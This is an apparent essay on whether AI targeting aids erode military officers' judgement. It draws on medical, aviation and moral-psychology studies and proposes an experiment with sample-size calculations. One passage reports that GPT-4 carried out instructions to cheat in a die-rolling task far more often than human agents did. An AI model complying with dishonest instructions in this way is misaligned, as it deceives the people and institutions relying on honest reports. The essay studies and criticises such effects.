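Medical trainees are a better comparison for a young officer than people solving fractions online, because they spend years learning to make judgements that other people's lives depend on. A 2026 review of randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, found that trainees and other less experienced doctors detect more adenomas when they use an aid. But none of the trials tested them afterwards without it, so the review can't show whether they had learned anything.

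Orzeszko and colleagues did look at later work without an aid, and found the opposite of what the deskilling argument predicts. They compared three endoscopists who had trained with a detection aid with three who had trained without one, on each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after qualifying. The doctors who had trained with the aid found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, and the others in 30.3 per cent. They also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss, more often (12.5 against 7.1 per cent). They took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although this time was missing from the records of more than a third of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think these doctors learned to look more carefully from the frequent alerts during training.

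That is plausible, since a beginner can learn where growths hide from a box in a corner of the screen. But the study is weaker than its 6,000 patients suggest, because it compares only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors ranged from 22 to 46 per cent before they had used an aid, so two groups of three such doctors could easily differ by five points by chance.

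Several trials have used AI to teach students to read medical images. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a 2025 review, medical students who trained with AI on 100 cases became significantly better at identifying hip fractures, especially those who started out weak. In another trial, students who practised with AI on only 15 chest X-rays did no better than a comparison group. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 junior radiologists learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who studied with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

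In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) gave 82 students an hour of training in finding tooth decay on X-rays. Half saw each image both plain and with AI's colour markings of suspected decay. A day later, without AI, the two groups scored almost the same, 27.7 and 27.4 out of 60. Alkattan and colleagues conclude that the AI did not impair the students' independent judgement. But both groups had scored slightly higher before the training, and if nobody learned anything from the hour, the trial can't show whether AI helps or hinders learning.

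*AI-driven intelligent training enhances clinical competence in oncology residency* (2026) is the only one of these classroom trials with a longer follow-up. Three months after training, junior cancer doctors who had learned with an AI programme scored 91 per cent on skill retention, compared with 77 per cent for those who had the ordinary training. They also did better at taking biopsies and at simulated surgery, so the programme may have been better than the ordinary training regardless of what the AI contributed.

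The trainees in all of these classroom trials were there to learn, whereas the engineers and the people solving fractions had a task to finish, and many of them let the machine do it. A lieutenant in a busy targeting cell is in much the same position as this second group, unless the army sets aside time for training.

A trainee can also learn the wrong thing from an aid by accepting its errors without checking them, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "mis-skilling". It can happen to experienced people too, but a beginner knows less and so is less likely to notice the errors. A lieutenant who learned the work from Lavender's lists after the army lowered the threshold might have come to think of police officers and civil defence workers as militants. That lieutenant could feel confident working without the software and still repeat its mistakes.

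## How far the evidence carries over to moral judgement about targets

Evidence about pilots and endoscopists applies to targeting officers only to the extent that their work is similar. An officer has to identify who or what a strike would hit, and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. These two tasks differ in how closely they resemble flying an airliner or finding growths in the bowel.

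| | Flying an airliner | Finding growths | Identifying a target | Weighing civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main skill | Motor and cognitive | Perceptual | Perceptual and cognitive | Evaluative |
| Correct answer | Instruments show it | A laboratory can confirm it | Exists, but may stay unknown | Only in clear cases |
| Feedback | Within seconds | Soon, but seldom about missed growths | Late, patchy or absent | Almost none |
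| Earlier unaided practice | Years, for the pilots tested | Thousands of procedures, for the Polish doctors | Years for some officers, none for newcomers | A lifetime of moral choices, few of them like this |
| Motives for effort | Own safety, licence checks | Patients' health, professional pride | The mission, orders, conscience | Conscience, the law, fear of blame |

The biggest difference between targeting and the other work is the feedback people get on their decisions. An officer who rejects a proposed target may never learn who the man was, and if the officer approves it, the strike may destroy the evidence. Even an accurate count of the dead can't settle whether an attack was proportionate, because the legal test depends on what the commander expected beforehand.

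### Why moral judgement might be more exposed, or less

The pilots Casner and colleagues tested could still fly by hand but had trouble keeping track of the flight and working out what was wrong. Judging a strike is more like diagnosing a faulty altimeter than holding a heading, because an officer has to keep several reports in mind, notice when one doesn't fit, and decide what to do about it. If cognitive skills fade faster than motor ones, an officer's judgement could be at greater risk than a pilot's manual flying skill.

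Scarce feedback adds to the risk, since an officer whose judgement has declined may get no sign of it. Holbrook and colleagues recreated this condition in their drone experiments by never telling participants which identifications were right, so nobody could discover from the results that the robot's advice was random.

But scarce feedback also weakens the case for deskilling. If officers rarely find out whether they judged well, they can't have learned much from results when they worked without software, so using it can't deprive them of skill they weren't gaining from practice. Anyone who thinks poor feedback leaves moral judgement vulnerable to decay has to explain how officers became good at it. Perhaps they learned by arguing over files with colleagues. If so, an army should worry more about whether those arguments still happen than about how many files each officer builds.

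Moral judgement may also decay less than flying skill, because officers keep making moral choices at home and at work. Most officers also care about not killing innocent people, which gives them a reason to keep looking carefully. Holbrook and colleagues found tentative evidence of this concern. When the robot disagreed, participants who had identified a civilian were less willing to change their answer than those who had identified an enemy. They seem to have needed more persuading to fire than to hold back, although participants overall still deferred to the robot in most disagreements.

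Still, conviction and everyday practice probably protect an officer's concern for civilians better than his ability to recognise them.

### Identifying a target

The clinical evidence bears most directly on identifying targets, because whether a growth or a target is present is a matter of fact. Together, the Polish, Japanese and Norwegian results suggest that experienced officers who still do some of their work unaided might lose little skill. The results can't be used to predict what happens to officers who never work unaided.

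People can also learn to repeat a machine's mistakes, as Vicente and Matute (2026) showed with an invented disease in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In the last of their three experiments, 243 people classified pictures of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. Two groups had an AI aid for the first 60 pictures, and it was wrong about all ten in which 60 per cent of the cells were dark. Everyone then classified 25 more pictures without help.

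Former users of the aid made errors on 24 per cent of the kind of pictures it had got wrong if they were unwarned, and on 15 per cent if the researchers had warned them that AI makes mistakes. The rate was 6 per cent among people who had never had the aid. The difference between the warned and unaided groups was not statistically significant.

The former users had not become worse at the task in general. On the mirror-image pictures, with 40 per cent dark cells, they made slightly fewer errors than people who had always worked alone. They had apparently learned the aid's particular mistake, even though 81 per cent of the unwarned users said they had noticed errors in its recommendations. Their average estimate of its error rate was 19 per cent, close to the true rate of 17 per cent. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports the same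 effect in three other experiments.

An officer could pick up errors from targeting software in the same way. If the software wrongly flagged everyone who often changes phones as suspicious, he might keep making that mistake after the network failed and he had to work without it. But Vicente and Matute's participants finished the task in about 13 minutes and had no prior expertise in it. An intelligence officer with ten years' experience might be harder to mislead, or might have adopted far more of the software's errors after using it for a year.

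### Advice on a moral question

None of the studies of pilots or endoscopists measured how people weigh one life against another, so they apply to judgements of proportionality only by analogy. Psychologists have tested more directly whether AI advice changes moral choices, but mostly with hypothetical trolley problems.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 participants whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. When it recommended pushing the stranger and gave reasons, 70 per cent thought this was right. When it advised against pushing and gave reasons, 27 per cent did. The figures hardly changed (77 and 23 per cent) when the researchers removed the reasons. Attributing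 the same words to an unnamed moral adviser made no significant difference either.

Krügel and colleagues suspect that people find dilemmas so unpleasant that they welcome any way out. If so, an officer facing a hard proportionality decision might find a recommendation most tempting when the decision needs the most thought. However, everyone in the experiment received advice, so we can't tell how far either recommendation moved people from the judgement they would have made alone.

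Reasons did matter in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a Moscow study in which participants heard advice on 18 dilemmas. In 12 of them, the advice went against conventional morality. One group heard it from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. The other two groups heard a synthetic voice, supposedly an AI, which gave one group only answers and the other a sentence or two of ethical reasoning as well. The voice influenced people about as much as the actors did when it gave reasons, and less when it didn't.

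Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, which means many people had gone along with the majority without believing it. With the reasoning AI, the figure was under 3 per cent. People who agreed with the AI therefore seem to have been persuaded rather than just polite, although they filled in the form moments after speaking.

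The paper measures conformity by the distance from answers "derived from the control group", with a smaller distance counting as more conformity. But the researchers had designed the advice to contradict the control group, so, read literally, the score would count following the advice as less conformity. They may have described the measure badly.

If the result holds, repetition may explain why the two experiments differ. Krügel's participants received one odd recommendation, while Venerina's heard a dozen. Someone who repeatedly hears strange answers from a machine might dismiss it as badly trained unless its answers come with reasons. Several people in the Moscow group that heard no reasons did dismiss it this way. Officers also use software repeatedly, and many systems now produce fluent explanations.

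The cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study changed their answers readily in both directions, but about a third finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their first one had, and only one cadet finished with a choice that protected civilians less. Conviction may explain this, since many cadets wrote that soldiers accept the risks of war and civilians do not. But the advice to protect civilians also came last, and the researchers never reversed the order, so the order may explain it instead.

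### Delegation and honesty

Officers also delegate work to software, and other experiments have tested how delegation affects honesty. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people report ten die rolls for money, with higher numbers earning more. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Of those who instructed a machine to report for them, about 75 per cent were honest if they had to write down what it should report for each roll, about 50 per cent if they chose examples for it to learn from, and about 15 per cent if they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit.

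The researchers assigned the 597 participants to these conditions at random, so the groups were presumably equally honest at the start, and a few minutes of using a dial didn't change anyone's character. The dial let people profit from a lie without having to state it explicitly. Similarly, an officer who lowers the score at which software lists someone as a militant adds people to the list without having to name them.

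When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked a machine for more of it than a human. Delegating to a machine was therefore not the whole explanation. But the human agents often refused. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that 42 per cent of them carried out instructions to cheat as much as possible, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4, now an old model. The people who refused gave up a bonus. This supports the view that conviction sustains moral judgement, though refusing a stranger when a few cents are at stake is much easier than refusing a superior officer.

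Sharing a decision with software may also affect how responsible people feel. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a simulated drone task in which participants who had a choice divided moral responsibility among themselves, the AI and its developer. An officer who thinks this way might put less effort into checking, but how people assign responsibility after a simulation is poor evidence of how hard they would work at a real task.

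### Whether any effect outlasts the advice

Most of these experiments measured people's choices within minutes of receiving the advice. The "lasting" changes that Tossell and colleagues describe are differences between some cadets' first and final answers in the same exercise.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) followed participants for longer. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly set up to change the rating, and four with one that avoided moral questions. When the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8 among the 47 people who came back. When it argued for strictness,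 the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, so they probably didn't realise what the persuasive one was doing.

Some of this change in ratings may be regression to the mean, because the chatbot always argued for leniency about acts that people had rated above the middle of the scale and for strictness about acts they had rated below it. The comparison acts can't rule this out on their own because their ratings started near the middle, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out.

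Even if the whole shift was real, it was a change of opinion. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to judge nepotism less harshly can still recognise it, whereas an officer who had lost moral perception would not notice that a relative was involved.

No study found so far tests whether people get worse at making moral judgements on their own after months of working with AI recommendations. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes the research on moral deskilling as mostly conceptual and narrative. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on responsibility for civilian deaths, had already urged armed forces to measure how people's decisions change when they work with AI.

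### A study that could decide the matter

An army could run the missing experiment on closed and invented cases, so that nobody's life depended on the results. It would recruit experienced officers and newcomers, test everyone without software, and then randomly assign half of each group to work with a decision-support system for six months. The rest would build and judge files by hand. Everyone would then be tested again without the system.

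Some of the test files would contain planted errors, such as listing a phone as the suspect's when it now belongs to the suspect's son. Half of the errors should be ones the software tends to make. If its former users missed mainly those, they would have learned to make its errors, as Vicente and Matute's participants did. If they missed more errors of every sort, they would have become worse reviewers in general.

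Other files would contain morally important details that break no rule and trigger no alert. For example, the file for a strike planned for a Tuesday might mention in passing that the suspect's sister, a doctor, sees patients on the ground floor on Tuesdays.

People try harder when they know someone is testing them, which could hide disengagement. The researchers should therefore get the officers' consent to unannounced tests, then mix the first test files into an ordinary week's work. Later they should announce a second test, allow plenty of time and promise a reward for accuracy. Disengaged officers should recover at once on the second test. After a further month of unaided work, officers whose skill had decayed should also have improved, but newcomers who had never acquired the skill would probably still lag behind officers trained to work without the machine.

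The researchers would also have to choose between giving both groups the same hours and giving them the same number of files, because officers with software get through more files. An army deciding whether to buy the software needs the comparison with equal hours, which would show the overall effect of adopting it, including any benefit from seeing more cases. Vallor's argument is mainly about the effect of approving a proposal instead of building one, which equal numbers of files would isolate.

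### How many officers it would take

Suppose that officers who work by hand catch 60 per cent of the planted errors, and that the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 50 per cent among those who used the software. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of judgements needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent power, so it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. It would need about 1,530 judgements per group to detect a fall half as large, to 55 per cent.

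If each officer judged 20 planted errors, 20 officers per group would be enough to give 385 judgements. But the formula only works if the judgements are independent, and a careful officer will catch more errors than a careless one. Holbrook and colleagues allowed for this by treating each person's answers as related. To allow for it when planning a study, researchers multiply the 385 by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per officer and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same officer.

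| Correlation (ρ) | Judgements per group | Officers per group, at 20 planted errors each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 385 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 751 | 38 |
| 0.10 | 1,117 | 56 |
| 0.20 | 1,848 | 93 |
| 0.45 | 3,677 | 184 |

Nobody knows the correlation for target files. The last row is based on the spread of scores among Vicente and Matute's unwarned users, which implies a correlation of about 0.45. But their five critical test pictures were nearly identical, so someone who got one wrong was likely to get them all wrong. More varied files should give a lower correlation, which a small pilot study could estimate.

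Giving each officer more files would not help much. At a correlation of 0.10, doubling the planted errors to 40 would reduce the number of officers needed per group from 56 to 48, and no number of files could bring it below 39. If one file in ten contained an error, an officer would need about 33 hours to find 20 errors, reading 200 files at ten minutes per file. The initial test would somewhat reduce the number of officers needed, because the researchers could compare each officer's score with his earlier one. Testing newcomers as well would roughly double the number needed, but an army with thousands of users could still find a few hundred volunteers.

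The catch rate has to be read alongside the rate of wrong rejections, because it also depends on how willing an officer is to reject files. Suppose one officer catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good files, while another catches 50 per cent and wrongly rejects 5 per cent. Psychologists would compare them using d′ (d-prime), which combines both rates into a single score for how well a person tells good cases from bad. The first officer scores 1.53 and the second 1.64, so the second catches fewer errors but is, if anything, slightly better at telling the files apart. If six months with software only made officers readier to approve files, that change could still get people killed, but more practice in building files might not fix it.

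### Scoring moral perception

Researchers can score whether an officer caught a planted error because it has a right answer. Scoring whether the officer noticed what matters morally in a file is harder, since experts disagree even about what the verdict should be. Dobos and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using fairly obvious cases, and they suggest that future research use less obvious ones.

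The survey by Statman and colleagues suggested that experts may agree about what is relevant without agreeing about what to do. The researchers could therefore ask a panel to mark the details in each file that any reviewer should consider, and keep only those that nearly everyone marked. Before giving a verdict, each officer would write down what a commander should know about the case. He would get a point for mentioning Tuesday's patients, for example, whether or not he approved the strike.

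The question has to be open, because a checklist that asks about medical facilities would prompt him to consider them. Someone then has to code the answers, ideally without knowing which officers had used the software. Tossell and colleagues showed that this kind of coding is feasible. Two people independently sorted 101 written explanations by theme and reached a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the kappa measures only how far they agreed about what the cadets had written, not whether the cadets were right.

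An officer may also notice the patients but not mention them in a written answer. Matched files would help to detect this. Half the officers would read a version in which the doctor works on Tuesdays, and half a version in which she works in another town. All of them would rate how ready they were to approve the strike. The panel would need to agree only that the patients count against the strike, not on the correct rating. If ratings differed less between the two versions among officers who had used the software than among those who had not, the software users would be responding less to a fact that matters.

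When the panel is divided on a detail, answers can be scored as in the script concordance test, which medical schools use to give partial credit. Suppose 12 of 20 experts say a new fact should make a reviewer less willing to approve, six say it should make no difference, and two say it should make the reviewer more willing. The most popular answer earns one point, the next earns 6/12, or half a point, and the last earns 2/12, so an officer isn't marked simply wrong for agreeing with a sizeable minority of the experts.

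All of these methods use the panel as the standard, so any blind spot its members share would count as good judgement. If the experts had all spent years with the same targeting software, they might overlook the same details as the officers they were scoring. The panel should therefore include people who have never used the software, such as humanitarian lawyers, and people who know how families in the area live.

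## Whether practice and better-designed aids can preserve judgement

An army that found its officers' judgement declining could keep its software. Vallor ends her 2013 paper with ways to prevent moral deskilling. She doubts that armies will reverse automation, because it is too useful to them. She would confine it to situations in which people consistently make grave errors of judgement, with intolerable results, and leave soldiers real decisions everywhere else.

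Shooting down incoming rockets might qualify as a task for machines, since people are too slow to do it. It is less clear whether ranking suspected militants does, because nobody has shown that officers with enough time do it badly. American policy also favours using AI more broadly. According to Ringquist and Thompson, the AI strategy that the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) issued in January 2026 foresees AI support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain runs from finding a target to assessing the strike, so officers could end up making few decisions unaided.

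### Aids that teach their users

Vallor also proposes software for moral upskilling. It could highlight morally relevant features of a battlefield, or show soldiers how well their patterns of decisions match ideals such as honour and restraint.

Software that marks schools on a map can save lives when an officer would have missed one. But an officer who sees every school marked has less reason to look for schools himself, and may overlook something the software doesn't mark, such as a wedding. The software might teach him more if it showed its marks only after he had listed what he noticed.

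Feedback on people's own habits has some experimental support. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practise fractions and then take a test without help. Most could use an AI assistant while practising, but it gave complete answers only to people who asked for them. Between problems, some people received feedback on how much help they had requested and what that might mean for their skill. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no more than general guidance, but one point if they had asked for the full answer.

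| Group | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Among people with the assistant, those who received feedback averaged about 66 per cent on the test and the rest about 60 per cent. The points made no significant difference. People who received feedback still asked for answers, but feedback made them less likely to ask again on the next problem (56 per cent did, compared with 70 per cent without feedback).

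The evidence for the higher test scores is weak because the researchers used one-sided tests and the 95 per cent confidence interval just includes no effect. The assistant alone had not significantly lowered scores, so there was little deskilling to prevent.

A targeting system could easily give feedback like this, for example by showing an officer that he had approved 58 of 60 proposals in a week and opened the underlying reports for four. Even those figures could mislead, because in a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's improvement depended more on how much independent reasoning they kept up than on how often they asked for help. The feedback on restraint that Vallor wants would be harder to provide, because somebody would have to write a standard of restraint into the software. Officers would then be receiving machine recommendations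 about their own characters as well.

An aid can also adjust its help to what the user still needs to learn. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes two studies of such an aid, in which 60 learners practised parking and racing in a driving simulator. Practising with the aid improved learners' unassisted driving up to seven times as much as practising with ordinary shared control, and led to half as many collisions as practising alone. Drivers know at once when they hit something, but targeting officers rarely get such clear feedback.

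### Regular decisions without the machine

The simplest way to keep officers in practice is to make them work without the software from time to time, as pilots must fly at certain intervals to keep their privileges. But the pilots' rules count flights whether or not the pilot flew by hand. An army adopting a similar rule should therefore count the files an officer has built himself rather than the shifts he has worked.

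French and Lindsay describe a precedent at the US Naval Academy, which dropped its required course in navigating by the stars after satellite navigation became standard, then restored it when the fleet asked for it. Sailors might need the skill if an enemy jams the satellites' signals. Those who can navigate by other means are also more likely to notice when the electronic system is wrong, which is close to Vallor's point about who is competent to overrule a machine.

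*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says the most straightforward remedy for skill decay, in principle, is to restore the lost practice. Officers who learned the work using the software would need teaching as well as practice.

Nobody knows how much unaided work is enough to preserve judgement. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a computer model of people working with AI, in which doing one task in ten unaided raised long-run human capability by 37 per cent and doing one in five raised it by 92 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how people learn and forget. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between assisted and unassisted work, but does not test the proposal. It cites research on expertise to argue that practice must include feedback.

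Building some files by hand for practice would slow the work considerably. Suppose reviewing a proposal takes ten minutes and building a file by hand takes two hours. An officer who built one file in ten by hand would need 210 minutes for ten targets instead of 100, so output would fall by more than half. If the hand-built files were worse, the practice might also harm civilians.

An army could avoid the second problem by using closed cases, or by having an officer work on a live case in parallel with the software and compare the results. Either kind of practice still takes time, and a commander who wants more targets will probably cancel it before anything else. A regulator can ground a pilot whose practice has lapsed, but an army at war is unlikely to take its targeting officers off duty for the same reason.

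Unaided work would also show whether officers were getting worse. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect", which is negative if using an algorithm has made people worse at deciding without it and positive if it has made them better. According to the paper, decisions can also change because people gain experience, the cases change or resources run short. A simple comparison of this year's unaided files with last year's could therefore mislead an army.

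### Judging before seeing the answer

An officer could also record a verdict, with reasons, before seeing the software's recommendation, and so practise judgement on every case. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think a case through.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But three versions of cognitive forcing failed in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

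Having people answer before they see the AI's answer also failed in a trial by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal, and half of them gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, then reduced its accuracy from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally zero.

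In the last ten recordings, the people who had answered first got 52 per cent right, and the others 65 per cent. The AI was always wrong in these recordings and there were only two possible answers, so the first group's final answers agreed with it nearly half the time. Their unaided first answers had not become significantly worse, but their confidence had fallen. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that they had come to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable.

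Schlicker and colleagues point out that recording a judgement first might still preserve skill even if it doesn't improve the decision at hand, but their experiment was too short to test this.

Giving an opinion before seeing the AI's seems to take only a little longer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors work through difficult cases. Those who gave their own opinion first took 57 seconds longer per case than those who saw the AI's first, or 92 seconds longer after the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions. The doctors who answered first scored 82 per cent and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources (75 per cent).

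At the rate reported for the first month of the Iran war, about 430 targets a day, an extra 92 seconds per target would take 11 hours of officers' time a day. Split among a staff of 20, that would be about half an hour each. For someone who spends 20 seconds on a target, as B. did, the extra time would make each review more than five times as long.

In the trial, Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently, but its analysis seemed to lean towards what the doctor had already written. To avoid this, an army would have to keep the officer's verdict from the software until the software had produced its own.

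First answers are also worth recording. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and were right in 379. Professors switched in 66 per cent of disagreements and senior residents in 84 per cent. An army with such records could see which officers defer to the machine most often, although it could seldom tell as reliably whether they were right to.

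Requiring officers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation may work less well under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own estimates moved on average about halfway towards the AI's, and the AI's influence appeared stronger when time was short. People also tend to dislike the most effective forms of cognitive forcing, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A tired officer could get around the requirement by entering "approve" every time before looking at the file.

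### Planted errors with feedback

Airport X-ray screeners rarely see a real gun or bomb, so software inserts a picture of one into the image of a real bag, and the screener soon learns that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare, and that they get hardly any feedback without the tests. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

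Officers who review a reliable machine have a similar problem. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. Planting an error early and revealing it at once might have made them more careful, though the experiment didn't test this.

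A planted file for a targeting officer might describe a teacher who shares a militant's name. If the officer approved it, he would learn within minutes what he had missed, which real strikes rarely allow. Such feedback would also have shown B.'s colleagues the consequences of dropping their fuller checks.

A screener who misses a fictional gun endangers nobody, but an officer who approves a planted target could set off a real attack. The army would need a safeguard to keep every planted target file from reaching a weapon, and one failure might kill someone.

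Testing officers with planted errors would take fairly little time. Adding 50 flawed files to 1,000 proposals would take just over eight hours of review, at ten minutes each. If 40 of the original proposals contained real errors, the share of bad files would rise from 4 to about 8.6 per cent. Officers might also become too suspicious and reject more lawful targets, which would give commanders short of targets an argument for stopping the tests.

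### Options instead of a recommendation

French and Lindsay want the software to always generate several courses of action, with arguments for and against each, because they argue that people would treat a single option as authoritative. The software could also remind people of the rules of engagement. They would still interpret the rules themselves and could refuse an attack that was legal but wrong.

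One of French and Lindsay's examples is Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians on 19 November 2005 after a bomb had killed one of their own. French and Lindsay cite Kevin Mullaney and Mitt Regan's analysis of a single minute of the incident. The marines failed to notice that a civilian car was riding too high to be full of explosives. Software might have reported that the car carried no heavy load, without suggesting what to do about it. French and Lindsay compare such an aid to the doubting colleague in Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, whose questions helped participants to stop obeying.

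Choosing between options exercises more judgement than approving a proposal, and a list of options would help with the problem Talbert describes, in which a commander sees only the "best" target. But the software would still determine which options were left out. If every option on the list were a strike, the officer might never consider waiting. If the options were ranked, he might just take the first. French and Lindsay's comparison of virtues to muscles also suggests that an officer who always received a list could lose the ability to think of alternatives.

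No known trial compares officers who receive several options with officers who receive one. Everett and colleagues' AI ranked five possible diagnoses for each case, and doctors did better with it than without it. But none of the doctors received only one diagnosis, and they did no better than the AI alone, whose score the paper gives as both 87 and 90 per cent.

The fast pace of operations works against this design. A 2023 handbook from the US Center for Army Lessons Learned describes developing a single course of action as the fastest way to plan, but reserves this for commanders who are severely short of time.

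### Whether simulated cases carry enough weight

Much of this practice would use invented or closed cases. Vallor doubts that war games and virtual reality have enough richness and moral gravity to form virtue.

Making training realistic is less of a problem in targeting than in infantry combat. A targeting officer sees people through files and video, so a closed case can show a trainee everything that was on the original officer's screen. Instructors can also study real failures closely, as Mullaney and Regan did with Haditha.

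The gravity of a real decision is harder to reproduce in an exercise. Someone who knows that nobody can die may judge patiently in training but hastily in an operation, when a commander is waiting. Airlines use simulators to rehearse emergencies they would not stage with passengers on board, but this is poor evidence about moral judgement because pilots perform much the same physical actions in a simulator as in an aircraft. No study found so far tests whether officers who practise on simulated targets judge real ones better.

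Planted files come closest to answering Vallor's objection, because the officer believes the case is real. If he approved one, he would learn that he had been ready to kill a family. He might never forget this, but it could also cause moral injury, so these tests too would need the officers' consent.

Vallor's doubt also concerns virtue, which requires more than skill. An exercise might teach an officer to notice a clinic on the ground floor without making him care about its patients. If most officers already care, as Hovd's view of ordinary character suggests, exercises may not need to teach them to care.

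### What armed forces require and teach

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and since revised. As Ringquist and Thompson describe it, the directive requires doctrine, realistic testing, reliable interfaces and regular training for operators. But it governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A program that only proposes targets is arguably not a weapon, so these training rules may not cover the people who use it.

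In April 2025, the Center for Army Lessons Learned published a data literacy guide for staff officers that lists automation bias among seven biases to guard against. Lessons like this may reduce deference, since West Point's teaching about AI is one possible reason its cadets seldom followed wrong advice. But such lessons give officers no practice in judging a target.

Ringquist and Thompson want the army to go further and teach staff processes both with and without AI. They argue that officers will sometimes lose access to the software, and that an enemy can study a program's limits but not those of every soldier. Both are instructors, and their view is not official policy. None of the requirements they describe sets a minimum number of unaided decisions.

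Filler thinks that military ethics education often focuses on complying with rules. He wants it to cultivate practical wisdom, with the help of role models who show how to use force with integrity. He also proposes that commanders must be able to explain when and why a system is reliable to earn the authority to delegate lethal action to it. An army could test commanders on this before a deployment, while they still have time to learn.

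### Changing the cell instead of the officer

On Hovd's institutional account, training individuals would miss much of the problem, and an army would do better to restore what the targeting cell lost when it sped up. It could send damage reports to whoever set the software's threshold, and make someone responsible for asking how the strikes together affect a district.

Filler considers last-second intervention impractical in very fast operations, so he would put "structural friction" earlier, in testing, legal review and limits on what a system may do. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think hospitals and developers are better placed than hurried doctors to notice a failing machine, because they can monitor results across many patients.

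Friction in testing systems and setting limits protects civilians from some errors, but it gives practice only to the people who do that work. The officers who review proposals afterwards learn no more than before, and some of them will later set the limits.

More reviewers would help both the cell and its officers. At 1,000 decisions an hour, each person in the 18th Airborne Corps' cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision. With 100 people, each would have six minutes, and the cell would still be a twentieth the size of the staff used in 2003. Six minutes is enough to write down a first judgement and compare some options, but reviewers would have that long only if commanders didn't use the extra people to approve more targets.
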